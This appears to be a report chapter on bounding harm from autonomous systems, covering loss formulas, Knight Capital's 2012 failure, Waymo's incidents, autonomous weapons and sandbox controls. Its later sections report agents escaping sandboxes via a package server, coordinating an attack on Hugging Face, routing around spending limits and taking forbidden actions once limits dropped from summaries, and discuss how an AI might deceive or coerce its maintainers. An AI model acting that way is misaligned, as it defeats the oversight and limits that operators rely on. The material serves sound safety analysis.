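Making harm less likely does not limit how large it can be. Suppose a monitoring program catches 99% of an agent's bad orders. The average loss falls sharply, but the worst possible loss stays the same, because an order that gets through can be as large as before. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that at least one bad order gets through. If each has an independent 1% chance, the probability reaches about 50% after 69 attempts.

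An agent with a $5,000 prepaid card cannot spend more than $5,000 on the card, whether it misreads a price, follows instructions that a criminal has hidden on a website, or deliberately wastes money. The card doesn't make a bad order less likely, but it sets a bound, meaning an upper limit on harm that holds whatever the system tries to do. Taking the card away would prevent any loss on it, but then the agent could not buy anything.

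A bound is especially useful for an agent that works alone, because it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem or predicting the agent's behavior correctly. But the bound is correct only if the limit holds. A $5,000 bound on an agent's spending is wrong if the bank permits an overdraft or the agent finds another card. Agents have sometimes got past technical limits that their developers believed were secure.

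### Calculating a bound

Suppose each action can cost at most $m$, the system can take at most $r$ actions an hour, and someone or something will stop it within $T$ hours. Then

$$\text{loss} \leq m \times r \times T$$

An office might limit its ordering agent to $200 per order and 30 orders an hour. If a supervisor is certain to stop the agent within four hours, it can lose at most $200 × 30 × 4 = $24,000.

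Something outside the agent must enforce each of these limits. The payment service has to reject orders above $200, and the software that carries out the model's requests has to count the orders. The time limit is often the least reliable when nobody is supervising. If the last employee leaves at 6 p.m. on Friday and the next arrives at 6 a.m. on Monday, $T$ becomes 60 hours and the bound rises to $360,000.

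A total budget limits how much an agent can spend, however long it goes unchecked. With $5,000 in its account, the agent can place 25 orders of $200, which takes 50 minutes at 30 an hour, and then has to stop. But if the account refills automatically each month, the total again depends on how long the agent goes unchecked, and could reach $60,000 in a year.

The possible loss also depends on the number of agents. A hundred copies with separate budgets of $5,000 could lose $500,000 in total without any copy exceeding its limit. If they all draw on one account that contains $5,000, they can lose at most $5,000. A company should therefore set a limit on the account as well as on each agent, because it can easily lose track of how many agents it has.

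### When the formula fails

The calculation assumes that an order can do no more damage than its price, which is often wrong. An agent could buy $200 worth of a flammable solvent that later burns down a warehouse. It could also delete a company's records, which costs almost nothing and could destroy years of work. In such cases, $m$ is the value of everything that a single action could destroy, so slowing the agent down or stopping it sooner hardly helps. A backup that the agent cannot reach would limit the loss from deleted records to the work done since the last copy, plus the cost of recovery. No dollar figure captures the harm of deaths and injuries.

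The formula also works only if the number of agents is fixed. An agent that can open cloud accounts might start more copies of itself, and if each copy automatically receives its own budget, the total has no fixed limit. Large groups of agents already exist. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a survey of incidents, lists 1,200 agents in an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. At $5,000 each, that many agents would have a combined budget of $6 million.

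Copies of one model share the same faults, so they could all fail on the same day, which is unlikely for many independent machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in a widely used model can affect every application that depends on it, and that models from different developers may share weaknesses too. The owner of a hundred identical agents should therefore treat the combined $500,000 loss as a realistic possibility.

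Links between systems cause a different problem, because one permitted action can have many consequences. For example, an agent might edit a shared price list that several hundred shops copy automatically. Entering a wrong price would count as one action toward the agent's rate limit, but customers at every shop could buy at that price until someone corrected it.

Stopping the agent does not necessarily stop such effects. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists ways that attempts to regain control can fail. Other automated systems may already have picked up the harmful output. The stop command may work only if the running program responds to it, so an unresponsive program can delay the stop indefinitely. Interrupting a program after it has deleted old data but before it has written the new data can also cause damage. The $T$ in the formula must therefore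 last until the harm stops, which may be much later than when the agent stops.

Information is the hardest case for this kind of calculation. An agent in a closed environment might have no money, no network connection and no way to change a file, but its output still has to reach someone to be useful. In Pistillo and colleagues' example, a single summary could reveal top-secret material to someone without clearance. Sending it would take no money, and nobody could make the reader forget it. Limiting the length of the output would not help much, because a password might be only a dozen characters long. This also affects the E.0 rating, because an agent that only observes can still influence the world through a person it reports to. Its environment is therefore mediated under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions.

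The formula works best when most of the possible harm is financial, every action passes through one channel, and a computer on that channel can count the actions and block them. Share trading nearly meets these conditions.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in its trading software. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the events in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

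Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its software, SMARS, took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent these to the market without a person approving each one. SMARS was ordinary software rather than AI, and had no plans or goals. But it acted directly on a live network, faster than people could follow, so the same question about limits applies to it as to an unattended agent. Like the agent that buys office supplies, it doesn't fit clearly into any cell of the efficacy matrix.

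The fault involved an old SMARS function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS. This code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

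When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. The server then kept sending small orders even after it had bought or sold enough to fill the customers' orders. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares. In other stocks it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later.

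In the formula's terms, each action was small but the rate was very high. The average loss was about $115 a trade, and the average trade was for roughly 100 shares, but SMARS made almost 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes. Knight had a control on individual orders that stopped SMARS from offering a price more than 9.5% away from the best one on the market. It did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had, it would not have limited the number of trades, only their price.

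Knight also had something like a total budget, a $2 million position limit on the account where unexplained trades collected, but it had not connected this limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At the average pace of that morning, SMARS would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop at that point would probably have prevented nearly all of the loss, although some orders would already have been on their way to the market. Knight knew how to build such a stop, since one of its trading groups had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies.

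Instead, how soon the trading stopped depended on people. Knight's main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior employees saw a large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from. Earlier, starting at about 8 a.m., an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

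Knight's staff made the problem worse in one attempt to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which left the old code on those servers, and new orders then started Power Peg there too. Having a human who can intervene therefore does not guarantee that a system will be stopped quickly, especially if nobody has decided in advance when to disconnect it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a system.

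The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls that block orders exceeding suitable limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period. The controls must also block orders that would take a broker's total exposure past a set threshold. These requirements limit the cost of each action, the rate of action and the total budget. But when Knight reviewed its compliance, it mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it responded with changes aimed at that error. In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case over SMARS, the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

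The harm extended beyond Knight's own loss. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so other traders bought and sold at prices they would not otherwise have got. Some gained and some lost. A working limit of $2 million would have reduced these effects by stopping the trades early, but it would not have measured them. It also would not have strictly capped Knight's own loss. Knight could lose at most $2 million on $2 million of shares it bought, but it could lose more by selling borrowed shares, because it would have to buy them back at whatever price the market later reached.

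## Physical limits of place, hardware, energy and maintenance

Knight's trading software could disturb prices in dozens of stocks because a network connected it to the whole market. A driverless taxi has a much smaller reach because it can hit only what is near it. It can go no faster than its motor allows, and it stops when its battery runs out. These limits hold whatever the car's software does. But a heavy car at ordinary speed can kill several people, so companies and regulators also restrict where and when driverless taxis may drive.

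### The operational design domain

Engineers call these restrictions the operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions, such as place, weather and speed, under which a driverless vehicle should work. The Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted for AI agents, uses the domain to separate its top two levels. A Level 4 car does all the driving within its domain, and nobody has to be ready to take the wheel. If conditions move outside the domain, for instance in thick fog, the car has to stop itself safely. A Level 5 car has no such limits and can drive wherever and whenever a competent person could.

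A Level 4 car can be safe partly because its makers keep it away from conditions it handles badly, whereas a Level 5 car's safety would have to come from its driving ability alone.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis in several American cities. Its domain is no longer narrow. In a statement to California's regulator of passenger services, Waymo (2026) said that the domain approved by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in November 2025 includes every type of road that a taxi or delivery service could use, including freeways, rural roads and car parks. Road type therefore rules out very little, and most of the restriction has to come from the approved map and from conditions on the day.

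Waymo can enforce a boundary on a map from outside the car by refusing any trip that would cross it, so the boundary holds even when the car's software misjudges the road. A condition such as "no flooded roads" holds only if the car's sensors detect the water or a warning reaches Waymo's staff in time.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the taxis' crash rates alongside estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same places.

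| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The top row implies about three serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. Among injury crashes, the smallest clear improvement was in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. There were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404.

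Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that driverless car companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It estimates human crash rates from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most.

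People often fail to report crashes to the police, so Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a national estimate that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly three quarters instead of 82%. In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries and called the data "unequivocal". The 841 is the difference between the number of crashes expected at the estimated human rate and the number that happened. Without the correction, it would fall to about 500 to 600, which would still be a large benefit. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries and airbags in this way, which probably understates its cars' advantage in those two comparisons.

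Other differences are harder to adjust for. The human estimate covers all drivers, including drunk ones, so passengers can't use it to compare Waymo with a sober taxi driver. It also doesn't account for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The five areas get very little snow, so the record isn't evidence of how safely Waymo drives in snow.

Waymo's earlier papers on the method were peer-reviewed, and anyone can download the data, but the latest figures are the company's own analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, independently checked an earlier period. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reviewed 736 crashes on public roads in which a car's automation was switched on, and judged that only 22% were bad enough for a police report. Waymo cars with no driver were in 64 of these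 over about 50 million miles, or about 1.3 per million miles.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets is therefore strong. However, it concerns the chance of harm and doesn't establish a limit on how severe that harm could be. It also leaves out dangerous conduct that doesn't cause a crash, such as blocking a fire engine. The estimate for human drivers excludes freeways, where Waymo has recently had its most serious trouble with regulators.

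### Closed lanes and flooded streets

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state after finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

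Waymo's cars normally drove on freeways, and the road's position on the map had not changed, but the cars failed to respond correctly when workers closed a lane. Their software had already missed ramp closures and construction zones in April and May, which led Waymo to recall nearly 3,900 cars in June. It also paused freeway rides in four cities. In May, it had stopped service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets.

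The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections. Its new order keeps the cars off freeways altogether. This protects road crews there even if the software is no better than before, because staying off freeways doesn't require the cars to recognise a traffic cone. It also rules out all the freeway miles they could have driven safely. Waymo stopped freeway service in its other markets too and planned to continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

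The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo had not yet found a remedy and had reported no collisions or injuries. The other concerned manual traffic control and followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already finished the update for this second recall.

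A software fix is also harder to verify than a road closure. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began reviewing the fix in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

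### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

When the software in one of Waymo's driverless cars cannot resolve a situation, the car can send a question to a human employee called a remote assistance agent. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that these agents work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. They give advice but do not steer. Only a US team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car remotely.

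In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This works because the cars rarely need help at the same time. Among the user roles that Feng and colleagues describe, the staff are most like consultants, who answer questions but usually cannot take over.

Outsiders know little about how well remote assistance for driverless cars works. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven American companies about their remote staff and found inconsistent safety practices and a lack of openness. Its report argues that remote assistance needs much stricter standards when a car has no safety driver than when a human backup is behind the wheel.

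On 20 December 2025, many Waymo taxis in San Francisco needed help at the same time. A fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E had cut off power to about 30% of the city, and traffic lights went dark. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

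Waymo's cars were designed to handle dark traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, and that the cars passed through more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But a car sometimes sent staff a request to confirm its choice before proceeding. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

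If 70 staff were on duty that day, as in February, and each of the 1,500 stalled cars sent one request, each employee would have had about 21 to answer. At three minutes per request, the last car would have stood in the road for about an hour. The real figures are unknown because Waymo declined, at a hearing in March, to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say how long the cars had blocked traffic.

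Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. This fits the evidence, since each car met a condition that its designers had planned for, but they had not planned for so many cars meeting it together. An operational design domain written for a single car does not cover this. A company could add a condition for the whole fleet, for example by keeping no more cars on the road than its staff could help in a citywide emergency. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows remote assistance needs to be regulated.

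The outage also exposed a weakness in stopping as the usual safe response. Stopping is sensible when one car has trouble, since other drivers can go round it, but hundreds of cars stopped in the same district block traffic. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some taxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the company's systems treat every car as independent.

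Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". Waymo has thus reduced its dependence on scarce staff by letting the software decide some cases that a person used to check, which should shorten the queue of questions from cars.

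### Three controls on autonomous weapons

Armed forces face a similar shortage of human attention, because a person may have only seconds to check what an automatic weapon is about to hit. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) proposed a combination of controls that does not rely on the operator alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) carried out the study with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

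Unlike someone firing a rifle, a person who switches on an autonomous weapon does not choose the target or the moment it fires. The weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a general description, such as the heat and shape of a tank, so whom or what it strikes depends on what is in the area.

Controls on an autonomous weapon's parameters restrict its target types, its task, where and how long it operates, and the size of its effects. They also include ways to deactivate it and mechanisms that make it fail safely. Users control the environment by choosing a place without civilians or civilian objects, or by excluding them while the weapon is active. Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

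An empty environment makes up for some of the weakness of human supervision, because a wrong decision does less damage there. For example, a warship may have a gun that automatically shoots at incoming missiles. An officer can cancel an attack, but a missile may arrive before the officer has properly examined it. When the ship is alone on the open sea, a mistaken shot is unlikely to hit a civilian, however slowly the officer reacts. The same mistake could be a disaster if a passenger ferry is nearby, and preventing it then depends on the officer.

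The empty sea reduces risk only if the weapon stays there and its shells land there, so controlling the environment depends on limiting the weapon's range and running time. Boulanin and colleagues therefore recommend combining the controls, and do not suggest that a commander who has cleared an area can stop watching it.

Current practice mostly follows this advice. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all are supervised in real time by a person who can intervene. Armed forces seldom use separation from civilians or human supervision alone, so it is difficult to say how much each contributes to the weapons'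 safety record.

### Doubts about relying on an empty area

The ICRC argues that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike an autonomous weapon could make would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active. The larger the area and the longer the weapon is active, the more likely people are to enter, even if the area was empty when the commander switched the weapon on. A weapon that works for two minutes over open water might pass this test, while one that patrols a road for a week probably would not.

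Landmines are the clearest warning against relying on a place to stay free of civilians. Soldiers may lay a minefield where there are no civilians, but ten years later a farmer's path may cross it. The ICRC classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because they explode in response to whatever touches or approaches them. Governments first tried to manage them with restrictions and precautions, but these did not protect civilians well enough, and many states later banned anti-personnel mines completely.

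Clearing out civilians also does nothing to protect soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The laws of war forbid attacking them, and a soldier's status can change moments before a strike. Similarly, a radar is military by its nature, but a lorry or a house becomes a lawful target only because of how someone uses it, and a general description of its shape doesn't include that use.

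The ICRC wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly. It also wants a ban on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict or explain, which could include systems that keep learning after activation. Both bans would apply even in an empty area. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limiting their targets, duration, scale and area of use, allowing them only where there are no civilians, and requiring effective human supervision. The proposal keeps all three of the 2020 controls and does not treat any of them as a substitute for another.

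The 2026 summary warns that armed forces are loosening the constraints on where and against what they use autonomous weapons. It expects swarms and the use of AI to choose targets to add to the danger. If weapons move from the open sea into towns, the environment no longer compensates for poor supervision. Supervision also becomes harder, because the operator has to tell a civilian lorry from a military one and may be responsible for many weapons at once.

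International law does not yet set a maximum area or running time for autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. In 2019 they affirmed 11 guiding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They also agreed that existing humanitarian law applies, as UN General Assembly resolutions repeated in 2023 and 2024. The ICRC is still asking for a binding treaty and warns that without one, present patterns of use may become hard to reverse. For now, the limits on place and target are largely customs that a commander under pressure can abandon.

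### Dependence on chips, power and labour

A mine can wait for years because it needs almost no energy, but a large language model needs electricity every second it runs. It also needs specialised chips, cooling, and a building full of other equipment that someone has to maintain. Utility workers keep the grid running, technicians replace broken parts, and factories in several countries make the next generation of chips.

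These supports would fail at different speeds if people stopped providing them. Without electricity, the model stops at once unless batteries and generators take over, and the generators run only while they have fuel. Without cooling, chips slow down or shut off within minutes. Worn-out parts reduce capacity more gradually, since software can often move work from a failed machine to a healthy one. A data centre with its own power supply and a stock of spares might lose capacity for a long time before it stopped.

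Waymo's cars are a small example of how much physical machines still rely on people. During a power cut in San Francisco, the cars still had power from their own batteries, but dozens stood in the road until people came to retrieve them.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research institute, examined whether an AI system could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not show that any of these routes would definitely make extinction possible, but they could not rule it out. They concluded that the system would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

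Operating without human maintainers is difficult. Robots could extend a data centre's life by replacing failed chips, but the spares would eventually run out. To run indefinitely, the system would need machines to make chips, mine and refine the materials, generate power, and repair all the other machines, including the repair robots. If any of these were missing, the system would eventually stop.

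Robots cannot yet do the physical maintenance that AI hardware needs. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that sense and act in the physical world, describes the remaining task as moving from "narrow automation" to more general abilities. It emphasizes reliability and long-term deployment, and treats sustained output as a separate problem from success in individual attempts. A robot that can change a server part in a demonstration still has to do it thousands of times, in awkward positions, while its joints wear out.

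Partial progress would still weaken the limit. A system with five years' worth of chips does not need its own chip industry to keep running for that long. Each job that robots take over also removes workers who might have noticed a problem or refused to continue.

Extinction may not require a system to outlive its maintainers. A disease can keep spreading after the computer that designed it has stopped. The requirement is more plausible if the initial disaster leaves scattered survivors, because a system with the goal of killing them too would have to keep working through the collapse of the industries that supported it. A system that does not act to preserve itself might still start a catastrophe, and a faulty one might do so without having any goal.

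### Harm by a system that still needs people

A system can do enormous damage long before it can operate without people. Knight Capital's trading software depended on people for everything and still lost $460 million in 45 minutes. Maintenance is too slow a check on harm at that speed, because a technician's refusal to replace a part next month does not affect what the system does today.

A system that depends on people does not give any one person much power over it. Like the warehouse worker who packs the unneeded cartridges, a power company has no reason to object, because it sells electricity to a data centre without knowing what each program inside is doing. An agent with money could hire an electrician or rent another server, and one without money might persuade someone to help or pretend to be a customer. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon include persuasion and deception in their list because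 people can do the physical work that a system cannot.

A system that aimed to keep running would have a reason to keep its maintainers alive and at work. This offers some protection against extinction, but people could still lose control. The system could get maintainers to keep replacing parts by paying them well, lying to them or threatening them.

Because an autonomous AI system depends on human labour, people could deliberately try to stop it by withdrawing what it needs. They would first have to know where it was running. Everyone able to supply it would then have to refuse, since a single company that accepted its money could keep it running. Withdrawing supplies might also do serious harm if hospitals or banks relied on the same data centre. Dependence on human labour therefore limits how long a system could last without any help, but a system with several helpers could keep running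 after one of them refused.

An owner can make this limit much tighter by choosing whose help the system needs. For example, a company could rent its agent's server one week at a time and let only one named employee renew the lease. If that employee refused, the agent would stop within seven days unless it found another server or another person willing to pay for one.

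## Technical limits such as isolation, permissions and spending caps

Companies also limit their agents through the machines, networks and accounts the agents use. Software can refuse a single request in a fraction of a second, while letting a server's lease run out can take a week to stop an agent. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents under test had broken into real organisations' systems or tried to deceive real people. Their reports give unusually detailed evidence of how these limits fail.

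### Isolation and network restrictions

A sandbox is a test environment that isolates a program from the machines around it. A container gives the program its own files and settings but shares the core of the host computer's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, which puts another layer between the program and the host. If the isolation holds and the sandbox has no network connection, an agent inside it can damage only what the sandbox contains. An office could test its ordering agent there with a copy of the stock records, and would lose only the copy if the agent deleted everything.

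Many agents need some network connection to do their work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one compromise. OpenAI ran its models' commands in sandboxes and turned off direct internet access for some tasks. But the models sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package server, which downloaded it from the internet and passed it on.

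A network restriction is often a list of destinations an agent may connect to. The list does not limit what the agent does once connected. A site that offers software to download may also let visitors open accounts, post messages and upload files. Isolation also depends on each permitted service enforcing its own restrictions. If a package server forwards a request that it should block, the agent can reach the internet no matter how strong its sandbox is.

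### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent that orders stationery would have a login that lets it place those orders but not change the delivery address or open other customers' accounts. If the login expires every evening, anyone who steals it has less than a day to use it. If each agent has its own login, an administrator can cancel one agent's access without stopping the others, and can see which agent placed each order.

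The worst possible harm is then whatever the remaining permissions allow, alone or in combination. For example, an agent can leak customer records by email only if it can both read the records and send email. An administrator who reviews permissions one at a time might approve both, because neither alone allows the leak.

### Limits on spending and speed

Companies can cap the cost of running an agent's language model as well as its purchases. Developers usually measure that running cost in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a token budget also limits how long an agent can keep going. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one session in Anthropic's 2026 incidents ended only when the model had used up its token budget.

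Time limits work in a similar way. Anthropic reports that the runs in those incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An eight-hour limit would have stopped them all early, though perhaps not before the break-in.

A spending cap does little to prevent harmful actions that are free. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address for its attack, and needed a phone number to register one. It tried several ways to get money for the number and failed. It then found a free email provider and continued the attack.

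### Resets and reversible actions

A reset returns an environment to a saved earlier state. If an agent corrupts a test database, its operator can discard the database and start again from the saved copy. The saved copy, like the backup of a live system, must be stored where the agent cannot change it.

Companies can also make individual actions reversible. Their software can keep deleted files in a holding folder for 30 days, or hold an order for an hour before sending it to the supplier. This gives people time to undo a mistake, but only if someone checks before the time runs out, so an hour's delay won't help if an agent places a mistaken order on Friday night when nobody is monitoring it.

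A reset affects only what is inside the environment, so it cannot recall an email or remove a file from another company's site. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. Giving each agent a new machine would not have prevented this, because the messages were on GitHub.

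### Stated and enforced limits

An office can tell its ordering agent never to spend more than $200 on an order. This is a stated limit, and it works only if the model follows it every time. If the office has the payment service reject larger orders, the limit is enforced and holds even if the model misreads the instruction, ignores it or no longer has it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that the harness, their term for the software that turns a model's output into actions, can also enforce limits through checkpoints where an action needs approval.

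An agent can lose a limit stated in its instructions without anyone deciding to remove it. A language model can take in only so much text at once, and a long task eventually produces more than that. The software then replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary can cover the agent's progress and remaining work but omit the limit.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, studied what happens next. Working at the Chinese technology company Tencent, they gave agents simulated office and engineering tasks, such as sorting a mailbox or restoring a faulty service. A program worked out the result of every action, so no real system was at risk. The researchers varied three things separately:

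- whether the instructions put pressure on the agent to finish, for example because of a release deadline
- whether a summary left out the limits on what the agent was allowed to do
- whether a tool for a forbidden action became available partway through

In Ying and colleagues' simulation, the agent could always finish the task in a permitted way. They counted a "loss of control" only when a forbidden action changed something in the simulation. This definition is far broader than Stix and colleagues', since cancelling a meeting without permission would count.

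The first study covered six kinds of task, five models and all eight combinations of the three factors. It ran every combination of task, model and factors five times, for a total of 1,200 runs. The results below combine the runs with and without pressure.

| Limits in the agent's text | Tool for a forbidden action | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Unavailable | 0 of 300 |
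| Present | Available | 28 of 300 (9%) |
| Left out | Unavailable | 0 of 300 |
| Left out | Available | 165 of 300 (55%) |

The zeros were certain in advance, because an agent cannot take an action it has no tool for. They still illustrate the value of enforcement, because without the tool it made no difference whether the agent had the limits in its text.

Pressure to finish had a smaller effect. It raised the rate of forbidden actions from 49% to 61% when the limits were missing and the tool was available, though one of the five models took such actions slightly less often under pressure.

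Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of task, each combining pressure, missing limits and an available tool. Agents took a forbidden action in 62% of 250 runs, ranging from 30% for one model to 92% for another. In one task, the agent was supposed to prepare to undo a faulty software release, then wait for the release owner's approval. The summary included the goal but not the need for approval, and the agents went ahead in all 25 runs. When the researchers repeated the tasks with the limits in view throughout, the agents took no forbidden actions in 250 runs.

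A final comparison used four tasks that had produced especially high rates of forbidden actions. None of 100 runs included a forbidden action when the summary kept the limits, compared with 87% of runs when it left them out. Shortening the text was therefore harmless in these tasks as long as the summary kept the limits.

Agents do not always obey limits they can see. In the first study, they broke them in 28 of the 300 runs where they had the means. Even no violations in 250 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, or one task in 67, which would matter for an agent that works all day. The researchers removed limits from the summaries on purpose, so the experiment does not measure how often real summaries lose them.

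The release's owner would face the same result whether the agent defied the approval rule or, like a new employee who had never heard of it, acted without the instruction. Ying and colleagues recommend that software keep the limits permanently in the model's text, which should help. Software that refused to undo a release without the owner's approval would have blocked all 25 runs, whatever the summary contained.

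### Broken isolation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions through the package server.

OpenAI's technical report traces the problem to training runs in May, when agents began leaving notes for one another on the server. By 26 May, some had reached the internet through it, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

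On 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about, then restarted its security tests on 7 July. Within a day, agents had found another way to the internet and set up a new message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

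Some of the agents' tasks were impossible by mistake, and METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, so the attack could not have improved their results. An engineer designing the sandbox could hardly have predicted that agents would attack for this reason. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but hundreds of others continued.

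Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity on its network. By then the attack was over. METR found that it had wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but does not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face had also replaced some of the stolen credentials. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, temporarily blocked all outgoing connections from its research sandboxes, and reported on 23 July that it had shut down the whole family of models involved. It found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

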